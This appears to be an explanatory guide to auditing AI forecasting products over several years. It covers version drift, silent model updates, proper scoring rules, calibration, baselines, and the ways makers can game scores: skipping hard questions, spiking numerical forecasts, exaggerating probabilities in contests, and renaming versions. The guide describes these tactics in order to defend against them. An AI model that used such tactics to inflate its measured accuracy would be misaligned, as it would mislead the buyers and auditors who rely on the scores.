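A company can test 20 systems privately and register only the best performer. The audited score counts only forecasts made after registration, so luck in the trial doesn't inflate it. But the company can still advertise the winner's trial result, and the auditor can't find out about the other 19 systems.

A maker can also enter systems through a subsidiary or a friend. Nearly identical forecasts on hundreds of questions would be a reason to ask whether two makers are connected, but they wouldn't prove it, because two honest makers may use the same model and copy the same market prices. The reasons makers give for withdrawing a system are equally hard to check. A bot that stopped because its owner ran out of money looks the same in the register as one that stopped because it was losing.

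The register also leaves out makers who never enter, unless the auditor buys ordinary accounts for their products and registers those products itself.

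## When the system changes but its name does not

A register may list a forecasting system under one name for five years even if its maker has rebuilt it many times in that period. Investors call the same problem drift when a fund changes its strategy but keeps its name and published record.

### Reading a fund's strategy from its returns

Sharpe (1992), in *Asset Allocation*, describes a way to detect drift from a fund's monthly returns alone. His method, style analysis, looks for the mix of standard investments whose returns best match the fund's:

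*R* = *b*₁*F*₁ + *b*₂*F*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*F*ₙ + *e*

*R* is the fund's return in a month. Each *F* is the return on one class of assets, such as government bonds or the shares of small companies, and *e* is the part of *R* that the mix does not explain. A computer finds the weights *b* that make *e* vary as little as possible, usually over 60 months. The weights must add up to 1, and none may be negative unless the fund bets on falling prices.

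Sharpe tried this on a Vanguard fund that held only shares. With no limits on the weights, the best fit put 110 percent in large "value" companies (those with cheap shares relative to their book value) and minus 70 percent in medium-term government bonds, which made no sense for such a fund. With the limits, the best fit was 70 percent value companies and 30 percent small companies. This mix explained 92 percent of the monthly variation in returns, compared with 95 percent without the limits.

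To look for drift, Sharpe repeated the calculation for one 60-month window after another and compared the weights. The Vanguard fund's weights hardly changed, but those of Fidelity's Magellan fund shifted during the 1980s from small companies toward large, fast-growing ones, as the fund grew to about $14 billion and it became harder to invest much of its money in very small companies.

Sharpe also used the weights to make a fairer comparison. For each month, he estimated the mix from the previous 60 months and compared the fund's return with the mix's return. In the late 1980s Magellan beat the S&P 500 by 0.18 percentage points a month, which could easily have been luck. It beat its own mix by 0.57 points a month, which is very unlikely to have been luck.

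An auditor can adapt this to AI by finding the mix of reference forecasts that best matches the system's forecasts. The references might be the market price, a simple fixed system and the past frequency of similar events. If the weight on the market price rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the system has probably started copying the market, and the auditor can detect this before any questions resolve.

Style analysis is slow to register a sudden change. If a fund swapped all its small companies for large ones a year ago, four fifths of the 60-month window still reflects the old holdings. Wermers (2012), in *A Matter of Style*, measured drift from the holdings themselves and found that a substantial part came from trades and a substantial part from changes in the stocks managers kept. A fund can drift without trading because a small company whose share price rises tenfold is no longer small.

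Drift does not necessarily hurt investors. Funds whose trades changed their style the most went on to beat those that changed it the least by about 1.6 percent a year after costs, although Wermers notes that an earlier study by Brown and Harlow had favored consistent funds. *On Mutual Fund Investment Styles* (Chan, Chen and Lakonishok, 1999) found that most funds kept roughly the same style over three years, but that poor performers were more likely to change. Value funds with poor returns shifted about twice as far as those with good returns. AI makers probably also rebuild their systems after a period of poor scores, and a better score afterward may only mean that the bad luck ended.

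### New names and new managers

Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005), in *Changing Names with Style*, studied funds that changed their names to match a fashionable style. Over the following year, these funds had average abnormal inflows of 28 percent (money beyond what they would normally have attracted), but they performed no better. Funds whose holdings did not fit the new name attracted about as much extra money as those whose holdings did.

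Espenlaub, ul Haq and Khurshed (2017) found that name changes with no fundamental reason remained widespread among funds after an American rule against misleading fund names, and that the funds making them underperformed. Some new names do reflect real changes. *Renaming with Purpose*, a study of funds that added environmental or social terms to their names between 2016 and 2022, found that their managers then reduced the carbon intensity of their holdings. An AI company could also relabel an unchanged system "version 5", so the auditor should number versions from the log rather than from the company's marketing.

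Changing a fund's manager but keeping its name is more like changing the model inside an AI product. Clare, Motson and colleagues (2014), in *What impact does a change of fund manager have on mutual fund performance?*, examined 755 manager departures from British share funds. The top tenth of funds beat their benchmarks by 1.56 percentage points a month in the year before the manager left, but only matched them in the year after. The bottom tenth went from 1.61 points a month below their benchmarks to 0.17 above. Khorana (2001), in *Performance Changes following Top Management Turnover*, found the same pattern after 393 American managers were replaced.

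Much of this may be regression to the mean. Clare and colleagues ranked the funds by their results in the year before the departure, and funds at either extreme would probably have moved back toward the average even if the manager had stayed. Bessler and colleagues, whose study Clare and colleagues summarize, compared past winners with one another. Winners that lost their manager and also took in a lot of new money did 3.6 percent a year worse than winners with neither change, but that figure combines the effects of both changes. Kostovetsky and Warner (2015), in *You’re Fired! New Evidence on Portfolio Manager Turnover and Performance*, found no evidence that returns improve after a departure.

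In *On the performance of mutual fund managers*, Baks (2002) estimated that 10 to 50 percent of a fund's abnormal return comes from its manager and the rest from the fund itself. If that is right, a fund's old record remains informative after its manager leaves, though less so.

### What changes inside an AI system

An AI maker can replace the model, rewrite the instructions, switch search providers, rebuild the scaffold or accept a different mix of questions, all under the same name. In Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds beat plain bots by 5 to 11 points per question, about the same gain as nine months of progress in the underlying models. A maker with a good scaffold can therefore keep part of its advantage when it changes models, much as a fund company can when a manager leaves.

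The reasoning setting also mattered in Metaculus's comparison of eight pairs of bots, but changing the search provider made no clear difference among eleven bots that used the same model.

A different mix of questions can change the score even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system has an average Brier score of 0.10 on company results and 0.20 on elections. With equal numbers of each, its overall average is 0.15. If the maker declines most election questions, so that they make up a fifth of the total, the average improves to 0.12 although the system forecasts no better. The auditor can correct for this by giving each subject the same weight in both years.

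Makers may not know that their system has changed, because many of them rent the model from another company. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when the prompt asked for it. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, reported dramatic changes in behavior between mid-August and early October, even through the same interface.

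In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 online model services for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words, or parts of words, of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they compared averages over time. They found 37 likely changes, affecting 29 services at seven of the ten providers.

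Such monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1. But it also detects hardware and software changes that may not affect forecasts, and it requires probabilities that most services do not disclose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an inexpensive method that uses only the replies. Its developers ran the method on 131 services.

A model's name does not reliably show whether the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. All nine providers in the study also offer dated or numbered names, which a forecasting company can use to avoid such replacements. Only two publish a central list of which dated model each general name currently refers to, and none gives outsiders a way to verify that the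 model it serves is the one it tested.

### Systems that age

A system that stays the same can become less accurate as its knowledge gets older. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a test that generates forecasting questions from each day's news. Over four years of questions, the tested models' accuracy fell by an average of 21.5 percent on true-or-false questions and 11.3 percent on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent news articles improved their answers but did not stop the decline.

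These were backtests, and some models had training data from the early part of the period, so part of the fall may be because they had memorized fewer of the later outcomes. But Zhang and Stadie ruled out memorization in their test of five leading models and still found a decline in four. A fund can drift in a similar way without making any trades.

A fixed system also drops in the rankings when its rivals improve. Metaculus's plain bot using OpenAI's o3 model finished second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, a nearly identical bot finished outside the top 20 of 173. Ranks alone cannot show how much of that drop came from the bot's ageing and how much from better competitors.

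### Keeping a version record and a maker record

A version record contains only one version's forecasts, so it describes a single system, but it is short and may include only a few months of resolved questions if the version is new. A maker record is longer because it contains every forecast the product has issued across all versions. Its average therefore includes systems that customers can no longer buy. An auditor can publish both records because the log identifies the version that made each forecast.

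Strictly speaking, any edit to the instructions creates a new version, so a maker that edits them weekly would have 52 tiny records a year. The auditor should number every edit but can score versions together if their forecasts are practically the same. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosing or retesting a changed AI system: new capabilities, a shift in behavior, or a changed component. The last two suit forecasting systems:

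- A new model, reasoning setting, search provider or method of combining forecasts always starts a separate record.
- After any smaller edit, the auditor runs the old and new versions on the same 200 open questions. A separate record starts if their forecasts differ by clearly more than two runs of the old version do.

If two runs of the old version differ by an average of 4 percentage points, and the old and new versions differ by 4.3, the auditor can score the two versions together. The auditor should always compare the new version with the first version in the shared record. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a maker could change the system greatly through a series of small edits without starting a new record.

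When a separate record starts, both versions should answer the same questions for a few months. Otherwise, easier questions could make the new version look better. The overlap also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the Brier scores of single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25. If each version answers 100 different questions, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.25 × √(2/100), or 0.035. If they answer the same 100 questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.25 × √(2 × 0.1/100), or 0.011.

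The old version must make its forecasts before the provider retires the model it runs on, but it doesn't need to be available when the questions resolve. The auditor should also state in advance that only the forecasts customers received count toward the maker record. Otherwise, the maker could later choose whichever version did better.

To compare versions that are years apart, the auditor needs controls, which are systems that answer every question and never change. One can be a downloadable model run on the auditor's own computers, where no provider can update it. But that model's knowledge will become outdated, so the auditor also needs a control without a model, such as a formula that forecasts the past frequency of similar events. If both controls get worse, the questions have probably become harder, but if only the model does, its outdated knowledge is the more likely reason. Metaculus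 has such controls within each season because it keeps its own bots fixed.

### Ten versions in five years

The table shows an invented record of a product whose maker released a new version every six months. Each version answered 200 questions, and a fixed formula answered the same ones. The lead is the formula's Brier score minus the system's.

| Version | System | Formula | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
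| 1 | 0.192 | 0.214 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.168 | 0.209 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.226 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.145 | 0.192 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.179 | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.186 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.123 | 0.181 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.170 | 0.216 | 0.046 |
| All | 0.164 | 0.202 | 0.038 |

If the system's and the formula's scores have a correlation of 0.7 and the questions are independent, the maker's overall lead of 0.038 has a standard error of about 0.004, so luck can't plausibly explain it. Version 10's lead of 0.046 has a standard error of 0.014, so its true lead could easily be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.07.

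The system's score worsened from 0.123 for version 9 to 0.170 for version 10, but harder questions explain most of the change, since the formula's score worsened by 0.035 at the same time. The remaining 0.012 is smaller than the standard error of the difference between two leads, which is 0.019. Without the formula's scores for comparison, version 10 would look much worse than version 9.

Version 7 also looks bad, but the leads don't show that it was, because their standard deviation across the ten versions is 0.015 and luck alone would produce about 0.014. However, versions 6 and 7 both answered 100 of the same questions, and version 7 scored 0.034 worse on them, about three standard errors. Luck would produce a gap that large in only about 2 percent of records with nine such overlaps, so version 7 probably was worse.

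The auditor could also compare version 10 with version 1 by adding up the results of all nine overlaps, but each overlap adds error. The total would have a standard error of 0.034, compared with 0.019 for the difference between the two versions' leads over the formula. In this example, the formula gives the more precise comparison for versions more than three releases apart.

A customer who needs a forecast this month should give version 10's record the most weight. A three-year contract will probably cover about six versions that don't exist yet, so the maker record is the better guide for a customer signing one, if the maker's skill lasts. That record also shows that one release in ten was probably worse than the one before it.

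### Detecting a change that nobody announced

To find changes missing from the log, the auditor can use the cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. It adds up small signs of decline until they are too large to dismiss:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is how much worse than usual the system did in month *t*, compared with the control and measured in standard deviations. The allowance *k*, usually half the size of the shift the auditor wants to detect, stops ordinary bad months from adding up. The sum *C* starts at zero and never falls below zero, so a long run of good months cannot offset a later decline. The auditor investigates when *C* passes a threshold *h*.

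Suppose *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4, and six months give values of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.6. The sum is then 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6, 3.2 and 4.3. It exceeds *h* in the sixth month and raises the alarm, even though no single month was remarkable. Because the sum was last at zero in the first month, the change probably happened around the second month.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. These averages assume *k* = 0.5 and independent months with normally distributed results:

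| Threshold *h* | Months until a false alarm | Months to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 336 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

For the invented product, about 33 questions resolve each month, and a shift of one standard deviation is about 0.034 Brier points. With a threshold of 3, the auditor would need more than six months on average to detect a shift that size, and by then the maker would usually have released another version. If the questions take three months to resolve, the alarm comes another three months later. For a product with 33 resolved questions a week, the auditor would need about six weeks plus the wait for resolution, and would get a false alarm roughly every two years.

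The auditor can find a change sooner by monitoring the system's answers instead of its scores. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly sends a model the same prompts and accumulates evidence of change using e-values, which are numbers that average no more than 1 if nothing has changed. In a standard e-value test, the auditor multiplies these numbers together as they arrive and raises the alarm when the product reaches 100. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1 percent, however often the auditor looks. A cumulative-sum test, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm.

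A change in the answers does not show whether the forecasts got better or worse. After an alarm, the auditor should ask the maker what happened and rerun the prompts to confirm the change. If the change is real, the auditor should start a separate version record from its estimated date, even if the maker cannot explain it.

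## Scoring probability forecasts over several years

A badly chosen scoring rule lets a maker improve its score by publishing probabilities it thinks are wrong. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example in which each forecast's score is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17 percent scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.80. Counting the share of correct calls doesn't work either, because a forecast of 51 percent then counts for as much as one of 99 percent.

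### Two rules that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score and the logarithmic score avoid this problem. Let *q* be the stated probability of an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a single forecast:

Brier score = (*q* − *o*)²

Logarithmic score = −ln *q* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *q*) if it does not

Lower is better for both. (Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so there higher is better.)

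Now suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster's stated probability *q* affects only (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The expected logarithmic score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above *p*, so this score is also smallest at *q* = *p*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if the honest forecast has a better expected score than any other.

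Here are five invented forecasts under both rules:

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 5% | No | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| 70% | No | 0.490 | 1.204 |
| 1% | Yes | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| Average | | 0.369 | 1.376 |

Answering 50 percent every time would have given an average Brier score of 0.250 and an average logarithmic score of 0.693. This record is therefore worse than no forecasting, entirely because of the 1 percent forecast. If that forecast had been 0.1 percent, the average Brier score would have risen only from 0.369 to 0.372, but the average logarithmic score would have risen to 1.837.

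Metaculus uses logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events, and the Brier score does little to separate good forecasts of those events from poor ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events that happen 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who correctly predicts which rare events will happen, but says 50 percent on every toss-up, averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but cuts the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and looks clearly better, even though an insurer would want the first forecaster.

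The logarithmic score is more vulnerable to wrongly resolved questions. In earlier work by Paleka and some of the same colleagues, an AI search service resolved 1 to 5 percent of questions wrongly. Suppose the error rate is 2 percent and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. By their formula, a forecaster who knows every true probability would then get a better logarithmic score by never going below about 4 percent or above 96. A second person should therefore check the resolution of every question with an extreme forecast, whether the forecast looks right or wrong, because checking only the apparent failures would favor the system.

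An auditor can publish both scores and state in advance which one will decide the result. A forecast of 0 percent for something that happens has an infinite logarithmic score, so the auditor also needs to limit how extreme forecasts can be. Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1 to 99.9 percent.

Published scores may use different scales. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those above. In March 2026, ForecastBench switched to a Brier Index, which, before any adjustment for question difficulty, is 100 × (1 − √*B*) for an average Brier score *B*. A Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50, and 0.16 becomes 60. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) notes that this does not change the rankings. The auditor has to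 average the Brier scores before taking the square root. The square root of a single question's score is the distance between forecast and outcome, and if those distances were averaged instead, a forecaster who believed an event was 80 percent likely would get the best expected score by saying 100 percent.

### Why good calibration is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 40 percent chance happen about 40 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Companies like to advertise good calibration, but a well-calibrated forecaster can be useless. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals meet to elect a pope, and a forecaster gives each a 1 percent chance. This is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred wins. Another forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. The second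 forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five front-runners won instead of one in ten, but is far more informative and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that separate these qualities. The auditor groups the forecasts by stated probability. Group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, all stating *f*ₖ, and a share *a*ₖ of its events happened. Across all groups, the share was *a*. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas:

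Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

- Calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²
- Discrimination = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)²
- Uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*)

Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is highest when half the events happen.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen. A system that always forecasts 30 percent has no calibration error and no discrimination, so its Brier score is 0.21, which comes entirely from the uncertainty term. Another system gives 10 percent on 500 questions, of which 50 happen, and 70 percent on the other 500, of which 250 happen. Its calibration error is 0.02 because it is overconfident about the more likely events, but its discrimination is 0.04, so it scores 0.19. A customer who learned to treat its 70 percent forecasts as 50 percent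 would score 0.17. As Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can fix poor calibration but cannot add discrimination. With a record of several years, the auditor can work out the correction from the early forecasts and test it on the later ones.

Siegert also shows an easier way to get the same numbers. The auditor scores the original forecasts (0.19), the corrected ones (0.17) and a constant forecast of the overall frequency (0.21), then subtracts. This works even when the system rarely repeats a probability and the auditor has to group nearby forecasts, in which case the usual formulas no longer add up exactly. The groups mustn't be too small, because with one forecast in each, the "corrected" forecasts would just be the outcomes.

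Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, show how much a real score can depend on the questions. They gave six older language models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 on the 1,502 questions that resolved after mid-2025, better than the 0.25 for answering fifty-fifty. A constant forecast of the questions' overall frequency of yes would have scored 0.216, so about half of that advantage came from yes and no not being equally common.

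### Forecasts that change while the question is open

A system may revise its forecast many times before a question resolves. Metaculus usually averages the score over the whole time the question is open, which weights each forecast by how long it stood. For the British growth question, a forecast of 40 percent stood for 14 days and one of 30 percent for the remaining 29. If growth did not exceed the threshold, the Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.09, and the time average is about 0.113.

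Averaging scores over time can reward dishonest forecasts when a question may end early. Suppose a question asks whether a company will default within two months, and the chance of default is 20 percent in each month it begins solvent. The honest opening forecast is 36 percent. If the auditor averages only over the time the question was open, that forecast determines the whole score if the company defaults at the end of the first month, but only half the score if the company survives the month. A forecaster would get the best expected Brier score by opening with 47 percent rather than 36. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the planned length of the question and entering zeros for the time after an early resolution. An auditor who uses Brier scores can do the same, as long as every system gets the same entry for that time.

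Most audits are simpler if they record forecasts on fixed dates, such as 180, 90, 30 and 7 days before the question is due to resolve, and score each date separately. A buyer can then see how accurate the system is at the horizon they need, which a time average obscures by mixing easy late forecasts with hard early ones. The time average is still useful for a product that promises constant monitoring, because it rewards a quick response to news. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's human forecasters did little updating, although it is an essential part of their method.

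### Skipped and cancelled questions

A system that answers only the questions it finds easy will have a good average. Metaculus instead ranks tournament entrants by total score and gives zero for a skipped question. Zero is the average entrant's score, so a good bot gives up points by skipping. In the spring 2026 tournament, FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 questions. Its average would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st, according to Wilson. A bot still gains by skipping a question on which its expected score is below average. *Scoring Rules*, an article on the Alignment Forum, warns of a similar incentive when a site compares forecasters with the crowd's average.

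*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes a different rule. For questions taken from prediction markets, the benchmark filled each gap with the crowd's forecast, so that entrants would gain no advantage just by copying prices from the market websites. For the other questions, it entered 50 percent. The crowd's forecast is too generous for an audit, since a product that failed to answer would get credit for the market's accuracy. The 50 percent rule for systems that stop forecasting also works for single skipped questions. A maker can exclude a whole subject, such as sports, if it tells customers and the auditor before the questions come out.

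Cancelling questions requires a stricter procedure, because the auditor who cancels a question may already know which system would benefit. Someone who has not seen the forecasts should decide, using grounds the auditor wrote down in advance, such as a source that stopped publishing or wording with two reasonable readings. A cancelled question is then left out of every system's score but stays in the published list with the reason. Metaculus cancelled about 9 percent of its spring questions, enough to change a close ranking. The auditor can check for this by scoring the cancelled questions with the answers that are worst for the leading system. If that system still leads, the cancellations did not determine which system came first.

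### Related questions and spiked forecasts

The answers to five questions about one central bank meeting are closely related, so if all five count fully, a system that guesses the meeting right gets credit for five successes. Metaculus gave some spring questions less weight for this reason and displayed the weights beside the questions. When Wilson recalculated the ranking without the weights, the same ten bots led, but the eighth and tenth swapped places.

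An auditor can group questions that depend on the same event and give each group a total weight of 1, so five questions about the same meeting would each count one fifth. The auditor has to choose the groups before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, the auditor could find a reason to group a favored system's failures together.

Forecasters can also raise their scores on some numerical questions without knowing any more about the outcome. On Metaculus, a forecaster answers a numerical question by drawing a curve that spreads probability over the possible values, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true value. One spring question asked how many aircraft Airbus would report delivering in a month. Because the answer had to be a whole number, some bot makers put all the probability into narrow spikes at whole numbers. If each spike is a tenth as wide as the gap between numbers,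 the curve is ten times as high there, and the logarithmic score improves by ln 10, or about 2.3. People entering their curves on a screen could hardly do the same. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that scores each whole number separately. An auditor can avoid the problem by using that format from the start.

### Reporting by subject and horizon

An overall average hides large differences between kinds of questions. In the Polymarket test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, while the largest average difference between any two Claude models on the same questions was about 0.01. In the spring tournament, the team of bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, although Wilson warns that the samples were small.

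The average also changes as a record gets older. Suppose a system makes 400 one-month forecasts and 400 one-year forecasts every year, and always scores 0.12 on the short ones and 0.20 on the long ones. After one year, almost all the resolved forecasts are short, and the average is about 0.12. After two years, the average is about 0.147, although the system has not become worse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's resolved questions lean heavily toward the shortest horizons.

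The auditor should publish a table with a row for each subject and a column for each horizon. Each cell should give the number of resolved questions, the system's score, and the baseline's score on the same questions. Cells with few questions should stay, with a warning, because a buyer needs to know if a system has almost no record on, for example, two-year forecasts of wars.

### Why contests reward bold guesses

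Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only if forecasters want the best possible score. In a contest where only first place wins a prize, they want to beat the others. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which the first thinks has a 20 percent chance. By reporting 95 percent instead, the first would win if the event happens, and so expects an 80 percent chance of winning.

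*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 100 percent. Contestants have also recognized this incentive. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

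A forecaster gains most from bold guesses when many questions depend on one event, as the policy questions for 2025 depended on the 2024 American election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin that decides whether a long series of later tosses will land heads two thirds or one third of the time.

The honest forecast for each toss is 50 percent, which gets a logarithmic score of 0.69. Someone who always says 67 percent scores 0.64 if the hidden coin favors heads and 0.87 if it favors tails, or about 0.75 on average, which is worse. But if another person always says 33 percent, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether language models make such bets, but note that the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with one another.

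Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest cannot always make honesty the best strategy if it picks its winner without any element of chance. They propose a lottery in which each of *n* forecasters has a chance of winning equal to 1/*n*, plus 1/*n* times the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the two-person example, the forecaster who believes 80 percent now expects to win 50.5 percent of the time by being honest and 49.4 percent by reporting 95 percent. However, a much better forecaster wins only slightly more often. Another version runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it will almost certainly pick the best forecaster.

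Metaculus instead divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total score, and considers this essentially proper when a tournament has many independent questions. When the questions are related, squaring rewards risk-taking. A guaranteed total of 100 earns 10,000 shares of the prize, while an even chance of 0 or 200 earns 20,000 on average.

An audit has no prize, but buyers may treat its top-ranked system as the winner, which can tempt makers to try for first place with bold guesses. The auditor can reduce that temptation by publishing each system's score with its margin of error and listing systems alphabetically when their scores are too close to separate. A record of several years also covers more than one election, so a bold guess that succeeds in one may well fail in the next. The auditor can also check for such guesses by asking each system for the probability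 of the event itself. If a system gives each of two candidates a 50 percent chance, but its policy forecasts make sense only if a particular one wins, the auditor should ask the maker why.

### Who picks the questions

Even a correctly scored record is of little use to a buyer if its questions are unlike the ones the buyer would ask. Most public question sets come from whatever sources are convenient. In the early ForecastBench set that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts, all following one of two templates. A typical one asked whether a country would have more events of some kind, such as riots, over 30 days than its recent average. Polymarket's questions lean toward cryptocurrency and sports, and Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has many personal ones, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that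 day.

The questions customers actually ask are a better source than their suggestions, though choosing at random from the suggestions would help. The auditor can draw questions at random from the maker's usage log, with names and confidential details removed, and compare the log with a separate survey of customers in case the maker has left some questions out.

Many real questions are too vague to score. If a customer asks whether a supplier is in trouble, the auditor would have to rewrite the question to ask whether the supplier will file for bankruptcy before a given date. Whoever rewrites the question should not see any system's forecast. Some questions will be impossible to rewrite, and the auditor should report how many and on which subjects. Otherwise, the audit could leave out the hardest part of the customers' work without anyone noticing.

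A purely random draw may include too few questions on rare but important subjects. Suppose 60 percent of customers' questions concern company results, 30 percent politics and 10 percent wars. The auditor can instead draw 100 questions on each subject. If the system scores 0.12 on company results, 0.18 on politics and 0.22 on wars, the simple average is 0.173. Weighting the scores by how often customers ask about each subject gives 0.148, which is a better guide for a typical customer. For a buyer who cares mainly about wars, the 0.22 is more useful.

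Customers' questions keep the audit relevant to what people buy the system for, but customers' interests change from year to year. The auditor should therefore also keep a fixed set of question templates and fill them with new dates each quarter, which makes different years easier to compare.

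## Choosing what to compare the system with

To judge a system's Brier score, a buyer needs to see a baseline's score on the same questions. If the questions concern events that happen only 5 percent of the time, someone who answers 5 percent to all of them can expect to score 0.0475. Lower scores are better, so a system that scores 0.05 on those questions has done slightly worse than that. On questions where yes and no are equally likely, a system needs some skill to score 0.20.

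### Skill scores and the choice of baseline

A skill score turns the comparison into one number:

Skill score = 1 − *B*/*B*₀

Here *B* is the system's average Brier score and *B*₀ is the baseline's. A perfect forecaster gets 100 percent, one that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. The auditor has to average the Brier scores before dividing. Suppose the baseline gives an event a 1 percent chance, the system gives it 3 percent, and the event does not happen. Both forecasts are good, but their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0009, so the skill score for that question alone is −800 percent. A few such questions would dominate an average of skill scores for individual questions.

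The choice of baseline can decide whether a system looks good or bad. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101 on ForecastBench. The table compares that score with three others from the same leaderboard.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | GPT-4.5's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50 percent | 0.250 | 60% |
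| GPT-4, released two years earlier | 0.131 | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 0.081 | −25% |

An advertisement could truthfully quote the 60 percent and leave out the −25.

Every audit should compare the system with a simple rule, such as always forecasting the past frequency of similar events. Such a rule takes little effort to apply and never changes. A system that can't beat it is no use for forecasting, but beating it doesn't show much skill. Comparing a product with last year's version shows whether it is improving, but both versions may be poor.

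Market prices are harder to beat, and customers can usually look them up for free. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The researchers found that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, so prices are a stronger baseline on some subjects than on others.

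People sometimes beat market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket's prices scored 0.101, which gives the superforecasters a skill score of 15 percent. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided; a Republican win would slightly widen the gap. Sixteen races in one election are a small sample, and about two fifths of the lead comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52 percent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 percent.

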